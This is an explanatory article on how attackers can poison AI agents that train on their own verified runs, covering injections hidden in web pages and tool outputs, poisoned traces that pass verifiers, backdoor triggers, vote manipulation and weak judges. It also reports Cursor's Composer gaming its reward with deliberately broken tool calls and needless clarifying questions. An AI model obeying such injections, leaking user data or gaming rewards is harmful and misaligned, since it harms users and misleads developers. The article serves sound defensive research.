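# How attackers can poison AI systems that train on their own successful runs

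## What a self-training loop is and what it means to poison one

An AI agent is a language model that opens web pages, calls tools and edits files until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. Many developers improve agents by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts automatically and training the model on the ones that scored well. This is cheaper than paying people to demonstrate the right behaviour, but the records used for training also contain any content from strangers that the agent encountered. Someone who hijacks an attempt that the developer later trains on can therefore alter the model itself without access to the developer's systems.

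Suppose a user sends an agent to buy a particular product from an online shop. One of the shop's pages contains an instruction, hidden from human visitors but readable by the agent, to send the user's request to an outside server. The agent does so, then finds the product and buys it. A program finds the correct order in the shop's records and marks the attempt a success. The developer has many thousands of attempts and reads almost none of them, so this one goes into the training data with the rest. The next version of the model is then trained both to buy the product and to send the user's data to the outside server.

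The complete purchase is an illustration, but its core comes from an experiment in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which compares two training samples with the same shopping goal. The agent clicks on the product in the clean sample, but in the attacked one the page contains a hidden element and the agent sends the user's goal to a remote server. The researchers wrote the attacked samples of that kind themselves. In another experiment, they planted instructions in web pages, and a working agent produced bad samples by following them. Of these, 1,242 passed two layers of automatic filtering and entered a training set of about 54,000.

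### The loop, step by step

The developer starts with a task, which for a coding agent might be a bug report and a copy of the codebase. The model's attempt at it is a run. At each step of the run the model sees something (a page, a file, the output of a command) and does something in response, so the record of the run, its trace, is a list of pairs:

(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), …, (o_T, a_T)

Here o is an observation, a is an action and T is the number of steps. Boisvert and colleagues write traces this way, and the notation helps show where an outsider can influence a trace. The developer picks the task and the model picks the actions, but the observations come from the outside world, parts of which other people own.

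After the run, a verifier scores it. The verifier can be a test suite, a check of the final state, a second language model acting as judge, or a user's reaction. Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls false negatives and false positives, respectively. The shopping run is a less obvious false positive because the order is correct, and the developer would have rejected the run only after reading the middle of it. For agents, it therefore makes sense to count an accepted run as a false positive if a fully informed developer would have rejected it.

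In the simplest arrangement, the developer then keeps the accepted runs and discards the rest. In others, the developer keeps every run and uses its score to set how it counts in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and the developer puts the updated model to work. Its runs supply the next batch of traces, which makes the process a self-training loop rather than a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

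Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, compress the cycle into one line:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t))

The next agent, θ(t+1), depends on the current agent, the trace τ of what happened, and the feedback r. An attacker who can write into the trace or influence the feedback can therefore influence the next agent, even without access to θ.

### Two ways of training on scored runs

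Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the plainer method. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train agents: sample several runs of each task, keep those that solve it, and train the model to imitate what is left. The filter has a purpose, since imitating failed runs teaches the model their mistakes. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, give the quantity that training pushes upwards, which in slightly altered notation is

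L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(y | x), summed over the accepted pairs (x, y)

where x is a task, y is what the model produced, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ would produce y when given x. Raising L makes every accepted run more probable. The formula has no term for how good a run was, only for its presence in the set, and a run that got in by mistake weighs as much as one that earned its place.

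An agent's trace mixes the model's own words with material from outside. *WebResearcher* (2025), which trains a research agent this way, computes the update only over the model's own output and uses the outside material as context. Applied to the shopping run, such training would teach the model what the attacker wants it to learn, which is to act as the agent did when the hidden web text was in view. It would not teach the model to write such text.

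The other method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an openly available family of language models. An established method scored responses with a reward model, a second network that stands in for human preferences. The Tulu team replaced it with a verification function for tasks such as mathematics, which pays a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. In the notation of Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, training maximises

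J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

with the task x drawn from the pool, the response y drawn from the model itself, and R equal to 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it does not. E denotes the average, so J is simply the probability of acceptance.

That probability is the chance of a correct response plus the chance of a hack, which is Moya and colleagues' term for a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The objective "makes no distinction between correct responses and hacks". A model that gives correct responses on 55 tasks in a hundred and hacks on 5 has J = 0.60, and so does a model that gives correct responses on 40 and hacks on 20. The two models score equally, although any developer would prefer the first.

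The methods differ in how they treat failed runs. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards them, while reinforcement learning can also learn from them. Xiong and colleagues observe that with rewards of plus and minus one, reinforcement learning resembles fine-tuning on the accepted runs while unlearning the rejected ones. The difference in performance is modest. On three sets of mathematics problems, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 52.3% after plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 56.3% after GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. A modified form of rejection sampling reached 56.1%. These tests involved only mathematics, with no tools and no attacker, so they are weak evidence about which method resists poisoning better. Both methods will reinforce a hijacked run that the verifier accepts, though how strongly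 depends on details of the algorithm.

### Training on one's own runs and on a teacher's

Both methods need runs, but these can come from a model other than the one being trained. Developers often have a large, expensive model, the teacher, do the tasks, and then train a smaller student on the teacher's successes. *Marathoner* (2026) is a recent example. The model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The developers kept the 40,820 runs that the task reward marked as successful, roughly a quarter of the attempts if each harness tried each task once, and fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. All of the teacher's sandboxes had network access, so it could have encountered text from outside. Nothing suggests that anyone interfered with the runs, but it seems very unlikely that anyone read all 40,820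 long traces before training.

Boisvert and colleagues' experiments on poisoned environments also run in one direction. The teacher model processes the planted text, the student model is trained on the teacher's traces, and the process stops. Because the teacher's weights never change, the number of hijacked runs depends on how readily the teacher follows injected instructions from the start.

In a self-training loop, the teacher and student are the same model, one round apart. Moya and colleagues stress that the model generates its own training samples when they explain how accepted errors can lead to more errors. A habit the model picks up in one round can therefore shape the data for the next. A one-way experiment can show whether a model trained on poisoned traces acquires the attacker's behaviour at all, but not whether that behaviour then spreads or dies away over later rounds.

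### Injection, poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines prompt injection in its glossary of attacks on machine learning as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The shopping agent received its user's request and the shop's page as one stream of text, and it treated a sentence from the page as though it came from the user. NIST calls prompt injection *indirect* when the attacker works through a resource that the system consults, such as a web page, instead of typing to the system directly. Indirect injection matters most for agents because much of their work is reading other people's material.

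An injection by itself affects the run in which the agent reads it, but not the next run if the developer resets the agent first.

NIST uses *poisoning* for any attack that interferes with a model during training, and *data poisoning* for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training data. In the traditional picture, an attacker slips bad examples into a dataset, perhaps by posing as a supplier. A self-training loop makes this unnecessary. The attacker writes a page, the agent reads it and acts, the verifier approves the run, and the developer's own software saves it as a good example. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. A hijacked run is only a successful injection until the verifier accepts it, at which point it becomes a poisoned trace.

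In one of their comparisons, student models that had not yet been fine-tuned received the same injected text that had worked against the teacher. They carried out the malicious action in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service work with tools, and in 41% on WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing. After fine-tuning on the teacher's traces, some of them poisoned, the rates rose to 100% and about 92%. The attacker needed to control only things the teacher read, and the poisoned samples made up 5% of the training data for τ-Bench and 2.3% for WebArena.

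A backdoor is a malicious behaviour that a model has learned and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The rest of the time the model behaves usefully, which appeals to attackers because a developer who tests it on normal tasks sees normal results. For the same reason, NIST adds, under the related heading of trojans, that the trigger must be rare in everyday use. Researchers report two figures for such a model, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of tasks, with the trigger present, on which the model performs the attacker's action, and the task success rate is the share on which it does what the user asked.

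The comparison above doesn't quite fit this definition, because the trigger was the injected text itself, including its instruction. The students already obeyed that text sometimes, and fine-tuning made them much more likely to obey it. The samples that the researchers wrote by hand are closer to the textbook case, since their trigger looked harmless and its link to the malicious action came from the training data. Poisoned traces might also give the model a bad habit that shows up everywhere instead of a backdoor, though ordinary testing would be much more likely to catch that.

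### Why it matters that the change is in the weights

Agents can also carry information between sessions without training. Many keep notes in a memory file or save procedures as skill files to load later, and an attacker can try to insert a false entry into those too. But somebody can open such a file, find the entry and delete it. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe changes to prompts and memories as discrete, reversible edits to text, but say changes to weights "cannot be precisely rolled back".

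A weight update spreads the effect of each run over a huge number of weights, and each weight also carries the effects of many other runs, so no single weight corresponds to the shopping trip. A developer who kept a copy of the model from before the poisoned update can go back to it, but must first know which update was poisoned, and then loses everything useful the model has learned since.

### A loop in commercial use

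Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI assistance, has described running such a loop on live customer traffic, starting with Tab, the editor's completion feature. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Cursor treated each acceptance or rejection of a suggestion as a reward signal, with more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. RLinf, an open-source project for reinforcement learning, rebuilt the method around a small model. Because it didn't have nearly as many users, it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to grade the completions. The small model's average grade on test problems rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a related model about twenty times its size. The gain may partly reflect biases in DeepSeek-V3.1's grading.

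*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues on Cursor's research blog dated 26 March 2026, gives the fuller account, which covers Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into rewards, which training uses to adjust all the weights. The company then runs the new version through its test suites to look for serious regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship an improved checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) several times in a day.

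The loop runs quickly because rewards from live users are noisy and Jackson and colleagues want the model in training to be the same, or very nearly the same, as the one that produced the data. In a test that split users between versions of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but further rounds of the loop can produce similar ones.

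The loop has also gone wrong twice, as Jackson and colleagues describe. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and at first Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. An attempt with a broken call could therefore never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor responded by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. The fault was in the selection step, where Cursor had discarded the wrong runs.

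The second, subtler fault was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer was not penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function ever reversed the incentive to ask them, and without intervention the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

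Such effects can also appear without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the more usual kind of loop, in which the model attempts each problem several times in simulated coding sessions and training updates its weights according to the quality of the solutions. The developers saw habits that nobody had asked for, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal and neglecting its other tools, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct them.

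Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make a loop safer in one respect. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while a real person trying to get work done will object, so each attempted cheat becomes something like a bug report. Much of this is right, but it depends on the user noticing. Needless questions irritate users and show up on a chart of editing rates. If an agent made exactly the edit the user wanted, but did something the user never saw while making it, the edit would stay in the codebase and the user would not complain. Cursor's published measures count both as good results. Cursor reports no such case, and no attacker had any part in either fault. Its experience is evidence only that this kind of training reinforces whatever the scoring lets through, including behaviour that its developers neither wanted nor foresaw.

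## How an attacker's input gets into the training data

Cursor's users supply the code and requests that Composer works on, and their reactions become its rewards. An outside attacker needs similar influence to poison a training loop. The attacker may be able to write some of what the agent reads, which then appears in the trace as observations, or supply some of the feedback. Some developers also accept finished runs from other people, so an attacker can write an entire trace.

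The more of a run an attacker controls, the harder it tends to be to get that run into the training data. Anyone can put text on a web page, but an agent has to come across it and obey it. A user with a thumbs-up button chooses the prompt and the score, but the model writes the response. Someone who contributes finished runs can put anything in them, but has to persuade a developer to accept them.

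An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for a developer to build on it. Boisvert and colleagues test this, but it is a different problem because the backdoor is in the model before the loop first runs.

### Content the agent reads

An attacker who can only plant content needs to know little about the developer's system. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its public side, meaning the form in which the agent receives observations and the set of actions its software will carry out. For their browsing agent, the observation is a simplified text version of the page, and the actions include clicking, typing and sending data to an outside service. The attacker has to know the actions because an injection can only make the agent do things it is able to do. If the agent writes a command that its software cannot parse, nothing happens, and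 a model trained on that trace would at best learn to write useless commands. This knowledge is easy to get, because many agent frameworks are open source and the action lists for common benchmarks are public. The attacker also needs a rough idea of how the agent behaves, to write text that it is likely to obey.

The attacker has no access to anything on the developer's side, including the weights, the dataset and the training settings. The attacker also cannot choose the agent's tasks, the pages it opens, or whether the developer keeps a run as training data.

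So the attacker depends on two things going right before a verifier is even involved. Let e be the exposure rate, the share of runs that meet an injection, and let c be the compliance rate, the share of those runs in which the agent obeys it. The share of all runs that are hijacked is then

q = e × c

If 2% of runs meet an injection (e) and the agent obeys 40% of the time (c), q is 0.8%, or 80 runs in every 10,000. The attacker can raise c by writing more persuasive text, and e by controlling more of what the agent reads. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls a large pool of websites. Controlling a single tool could work just as well if the agent calls it in most of its tasks.

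### The environment-poisoning experiment

Boisvert and colleagues tried this on both of their benchmarks, with a teacher model collecting the traces and a smaller student learning from them. They write the observation that the attacker wants the teacher to see as

o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the ordinary content, t is a trigger and j is the injected instructions. The instructions lead the teacher to perform a malicious action, a†, and the pair (o†, a†) goes into the trace. In principle, the attacker needs j only while the teacher is collecting data. A student that learned to connect t with a† would later act on t alone, and t can be a harmless-looking piece of text that contains no instruction at all.

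For WebArena, the researchers collected traces without human supervision, following NNetNav, a published method in which an agent explores websites and language models turn the results into training examples. The injection was an instruction for the agent to send its current goal to an outside address, and the researchers hid it in a page element that human visitors cannot see.

These traces had to pass two filters, both run by language models, before entering the training set. In goal relabelling, a model writes a task that fits what the agent did. This is sensible when an agent is exploring, because an agent that looks for a product and ends up on the returns page has still shown how to get there. In quality scoring, a model grades the result, and the pipeline drops poor examples. Relabelling offers little protection against a hijacking, because it fits the goal to the agent's behaviour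 instead of checking that behaviour against a user's fixed request. The final set of about 54,000 samples included 1,242 poisoned ones that had passed both filters. The samples that the paper illustrates are single steps, each with a page and the agent's action on it, so the poisoned samples may have come from fewer than 1,242 hijacked runs.

On τ-Bench, the agent uses tools to handle customer service for an online retailer. In the experiment, the attacker controlled one tool, which looked like a legitimate part of the company's compliance system, and put the injection in the text it returned. The teacher treated the injected instructions as a compliance requirement and sent the customer's personal details to a remote server. This produced 200 poisoned samples in a set of about 4,000.

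Boisvert and colleagues do not report any filter for those 200 samples from the compromised tool. They did filter a separate τ-Bench dataset, which they poisoned by hand, by running a teacher ten times on each of 500 tasks and keeping only the runs that earned the full reward. The WebArena experiment therefore shows that hijacked behaviour can survive automatic screening, while the τ-Bench experiment with the compromised tool may show only that a teacher obeyed an injection and that a student learned from it.

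For τ-Bench, the student was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which the researchers tested three times on 115 retail tasks. For WebArena, it was an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which they tested twice on 165 web tasks.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Where the injection was | Output of a tool | Hidden page element |
| Poisoned share of training samples | 5% | 2.3% |
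| Student obeys the injection, after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Student completes the user's task, before training | 22.61% | 0.6% |
| Student completes the user's task, after training | 43.77% | 16.27% |

After training, the students obeyed the injection nearly every time, but the poison may not be the only cause. Fine-tuning also made both students much better at their tasks, and a model that uses its tools better may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Showing the same injection to a student fine-tuned on an equal number of clean traces would separate the two effects.

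The test also left the injection in place, so it measured obedience to j and did not show whether t alone would have been enough. An attacker who still needs the full injection has to get it past whatever filters protect the finished product. Even so, an agent that obeys a known injection in more than nine tasks out of ten is very useful to an attacker.

The students' runs never became training data, so this was not a closed loop either, and all the training was by imitation. Boisvert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes would be unlikely to remove the behaviour and might strengthen it, because the poisoned students still do well at their tasks. This is a reasonable expectation, but they did not test it.

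Automatically generated data other than agents' traces is also at risk. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that prompt injection can reach the synthetic examples used to update a safety classifier.

### Feedback from ordinary user accounts

Many products let users rate answers, and some developers train on the ratings. This can look safe because any one user's votes are a tiny part of the total, and because users can only vote on what the model wrote, so they cannot submit a false statement of their own and mark it as a good answer.

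*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The attacker has an ordinary account and controls the prompt and the vote, but the model writes every response. The attacker therefore writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a correct answer or the attacker's preferred one, for example by asking it to pick between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the preferred answer and downvotes the other.

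The attacker asks for an even split because they can't upvote an answer that never appears, and upvoting one that the model always gives would teach it almost nothing. Models readily followed the request. The attacker's answer appeared in 43% of responses from GPT-5, about 47% from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 68% from Zephyr, a model of the same size that the researchers used for their main results. They did not train GPT-5, and included it only to see whether a strong model would produce the mixture of answers that the attack needs.

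Most of the training used KTO, a method that learns from single up and down votes. It minimises

L(θ) = E[1 − σ(f β (r(x, y) − z(x)))], with r(x, y) = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The vote f is +1 or −1. The quantity r measures how much more probable the response y has become than it was under the reference model π_ref, and z is the average of r over the model's own responses to the same prompt. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. Minimising L makes upvoted responses more probable and downvoted ones less so. The user affects the formula only through x and f, and a vote cast in bad faith has the same effect as an honest one.

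Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback logs. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news and write code that skips a standard security check when contacting a server. They then asked the model about these subjects without the attacker's special prompt.

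The attack worked well when the model had to choose between two answers. The model accepted the invented animal as real on 51% of questions, up from 5%, or on 65% if the attacker had added the question of interest to the end of each prompt. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97%. Acceptance of the false news rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general-knowledge test changed little, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the attack.

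When asked an open question, such as what the animal was or what the market was doing, the model still gave its original answers after training on sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them came from the attacker. In a preliminary test on the animal, the false answer appeared in 16% of responses when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples. People usually ask open questions, so the two-choice results probably overstate how often false facts of this kind would reach them.

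The insecure code was the exception. The model chose it in 53% of two-choice questions, which is close to chance, but wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions to open coding problems, with only 200 examples from the attacker. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between two things it already knows how to do than to replace a fact it knows with a new one. If they are right, agents could be fairly easy targets. In the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues, the malicious action was an ordinary tool call that the agent could already make, and it did harm only because the agent made it at the wrong moment.

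The training method also made more difference than Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. Under DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the false claim about the animal appeared in 5% of open answers. For two-choice questions, they report 11%, but it is unclear whether this is the rate or the increase. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but either reading is far below 65%, and it would be fairer to say the attack worked weakly.

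A single user could cast 200 votes in a few evenings. Casting 5,000 from one account should attract attention, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts. Dilution by honest users weakened the attack less than one might expect. With 100 examples from the attacker among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, though the untrained model already did so 34% of the time, and this was again a two-choice test.

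An attacker of this kind has to know or guess both that the product's ratings feed into training and what later users will ask. The attacker can't control the wording of the model's responses, other people's votes or any screening of the feedback.

Here, Zephyr answered questions without tools or outside content to read. A malicious user of a coding agent would control more of the process, because the user provides both the files the agent reads and the reaction that sets the reward. They could in principle plant an injection in the files and then approve the agent's response to it. But each of Cursor's training cycles draws on billions of tokens from its users, so one account's sessions would be a very small part of the data. Hillel and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and their results give little indication of how it would turn out.

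### Runs contributed by other participants

Developers can buy runs from vendors or download them from public collections instead of producing their own. In decentralised training, many participants generate runs for one shared model. An attacker who supplies a run writes both the observations and the actions, so the compliance rate no longer matters because the attacker does not have to persuade an agent.

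Boisvert and colleagues model this as an attacker who poses as a data provider and hands over traces of the form

τ† = {(o_1, a_1), …, (o†, a†), …, (o_T, a_T)}

Most of such a trace is good, but at one step an observation containing the trigger comes just before the malicious action. The agent then returns to the task. For τ-Bench, the researchers took successful runs, inserted a harmless-looking passage into the result of an ordinary tool call, and followed it with a call that leaked the customer's data. When these samples made up 5% of the training set, the seven-billion-parameter student model leaked data in 99.7% of test tasks where the trigger was present.

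This experiment fills part of the gap left by the environment-poisoning experiment. The trigger passage gave no instructions, so the student must have learned from the training data to respond to it with the leak. Planted instructions can make a teacher produce malicious samples, and similar samples can teach a student to respond to text that contains no instructions. An attacker could probably do both in sequence, starting with only a web page, but neither experiment tested the whole attack.

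The contributor needs to know as much about formats and permitted actions as someone who plants content, since the developer can't use traces that break the rules. The contributor also needs the developer as a customer, or at least a place in a collection that the developer will download. The contributor can't access other contributors' data or the developer's training settings, and may not know what share of the final dataset the poisoned traces will make up. A developer who receives only the trace can't confirm from it that the page or tool result it records ever existed. The developer would have to repeat the run to check, and by then a web page may have changed.

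### Known incidents

A limited search found no public case of an outsider poisoning a self-training loop in production. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because developers seldom publish the traces they train on and an attacker with a working backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret. Without a public case, concern about these attacks rests on experiments and on incidents that partly resemble them.

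The closest incident involved a model's training data, but not data from its own runs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on those repositories, and in 2025 the planted text allowed users to get around the model's safety guardrails. The paper treats this as a successful backdoor by one person acting alone, but its source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the attacker. If the claim is accurate, a stranger's text can get through a major developer's data collection and change how the finished model behaves, though the incident does not show that such text can hijack an agent and pass a verifier.

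Others are trying something similar for political reasons. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the internet with misleading or corrupted material, hoping future models will learn from it. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from, with changes that people barely notice. These efforts target data developers scrape from the web, and most aim to make models worse in general. That is a poor strategy against a self-training loop, because its verifier is meant to reject bad work. An attacker targeting such a loop would want the agent to do the task well and add one unwanted action.

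Companies looking for free advertising have come closer to this pattern. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026), Microsoft researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 organisations in 14 industries over 60 days, all meant to make AI assistants remember particular companies or websites as trustworthy. Some of the prompts were built into buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened an assistant with the instruction already filled in, and if the assistant obeyed, it could favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

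The Microsoft findings concern prompts that targeted the assistants' stored memory, which users can inspect and clear, rather than their training. They still suggest that some agents on the open web encounter injected prompts, and that ordinary businesses are among those planting them. An injection can also poison a model without anyone planning it. This would happen if an assistant obeyed one of these prompts while producing a good summary, and its developer later trained on that session.

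## Why a verifier scores a hijacked run as a success

Most verifiers check whether the agent did the task and not what else it did, so a hijacked run can pass easily. In the shopping example, the program checked the order accurately, but it did not check whether the agent had sent the data to an outside server.

A verifier can accept a hijacked run for any of three reasons. The harmful action may lie outside what it checks. A language model acting as judge may see the action but fail to recognise it as harmful. Or the attacker's text, which is part of the trace, may influence the judge's verdict. A better judge model could misjudge fewer of the actions it sees, but it will still miss any action that the developer left out of the record it receives.

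### Actions outside the check

A test suite for a coding agent runs the finished code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't check how the agent produced the code, including which commands it ran, which files it read or what data it sent elsewhere. It also doesn't check what the code does on other inputs, so an agent could add an unsafe function alongside a correct bug fix and still pass.

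Tests miss some of the incorrect code they are meant to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and collects the rates they measured. In one, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In another, Rajan searched for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks with a loophole, so the share of accepted patches that are wrong should be much lower for an agent that is trying to fix the bug. A hijacked agent doesn't need such a loophole, because it can fix the bug properly and also do the attacker's work.

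Comparing final states fails in a different way, by missing any action that leaves the state unchanged. τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, relies partly on checking the company's database at the end of a run. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. Only writes change the database, so the check can only detect writes. If the agent sends a customer's details to an outside server, the database doesn't change.

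An unwanted database write, such as cancelling a second order, is much more likely to fail the check. Cao and colleagues found that τ-Bench's database checks penalise any unexpected change, including some that are part of a legitimate alternative way to reach the user's goal. The checks don't detect side effects outside the database.

Cao and colleagues also measured how often τ-Bench counts a run as a success despite improper conduct in ordinary use. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts against the company's policies. A successful run counted as clean only if the agent followed the policies, stated them correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one of these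 conditions, as did 76% of Mistral's on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. Counting these runs as failures cut Mistral's success rate on retail tasks from 68% to 16%. The researchers then read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed violations in 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model.

These runs involved no attacker, and many of the violations were things the agent said, such as an invented rule or a wrong price. The judge gave all three models a perfect score for protecting personal data. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore not an estimate of how often a hijacked run would pass, but it does show that outcome checks can pass a lot of conduct a developer would reject, even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

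Scripted checks can also miss harm, although their strictness about the task can make them look safer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) includes an audit of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Annotators reviewed every run that the test scripts had accepted and found no false positives, but they found about 35 valid runs that the scripts had rejected. In one, the agent had added a column at position D of a spreadsheet, but the script checked only column C. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), for which experts labelled more than 1,300 runs by web agents, likewise found that rule-based checks tend to reject valid work. A script that checks only column C would also miss an unwanted change in column F.

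Mathematics problems usually get an even narrower check. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, and the working doesn't affect the score. This method can reliably reject wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a test by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accepted no incorrect ones.

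That false-positive rate of zero depends on what counts as incorrect. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive if the developer also cares about the reasoning. The same applies to a run in which a research agent finds the right answer but leaks a document. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer can still accept every such run.

Users who approve an agent's work normally see the result and perhaps a summary of the steps, and even people who see the full record miss problems. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators judge 106 runs by a web agent, first with only the record of the run and a list of criteria, and then after seeing an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded,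 nearly all from success to failure, after the verifier identified a problem they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to the verifier, but an ordinary user is unlikely to be more careful than a trained annotator and sees less of the run.

### Judges that misread the run

A model judge could in principle catch all of these side effects, because it can read the whole trace. In practice, what it catches depends on which parts of the trace the developer gives it and what the developer asks about them.

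The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. If the agent sent data to an outside server without changing the screen, this judge would have no evidence of it. WebJudge, another automatic judge, receives the full list of actions but at most five screenshots. The filter in *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training runs, checks whether the final screen fits a description of the task. It agreed with human annotators on 87 of 100 runs, and most of the disagreements were minor, but the annotators also judged only success or failure.

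Rosset and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with their own design, the Universal Verifier, which picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They used 140 runs that their own experts labelled and the 106 that the outside annotators labelled. In the table, a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepted, and a false negative is a successful run that it rejected. Each cell gives the rate for the experts' set first, then the rate for the outside annotators' set.

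| Judge | Underlying model | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

With a stronger model, the older judges accepted fewer bad runs but rejected more good ones. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false positives on both sets, which Rosset and colleagues credit more to its design than to the underlying model. However, the samples are small, and every run came from a single seven-billion-parameter agent.

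Stronger agents may be harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of non-agent tasks by Zhou and colleagues, in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Adding more judges may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by Kohli, in which nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

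A well-designed check can do much better. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge that filters training data for agents that use both a screen and a command line. Three annotators, who could not see the judge's scores, re-scored 480 runs it had accepted and found 475 full successes and five partial ones. Of 480 rejected runs, 25 were full successes. But the annotators were rating the agent's success, and a judge could do well on that measure while missing every hijacked run.

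The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, writes its success criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. No such list can include every way a task might go wrong, so the verifier makes another pass through the run to look for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues did not test this pass on hijacked runs, and a hidden data transfer may be harder to spot than an unwanted purchase.

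Judge models can often find improper actions when developers ask them to look. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses a judge to check whether agents stay within the limits of a job. Five people labelled 100 runs and all agreed on 68, and the judge gave the same verdict on 67 of those. Its false alarms were mostly on runs where at least one person had also seen a violation. In a second sample, drawn from runs that had failed an automatic check, people confirmed 36 of the 50 violations that the judge reported. The judge reported too many violations, whereas verifiers that check only success miss them. This suggests that many side effects are missed because developers don't ask about them, and fewer because judge models can't recognise them.

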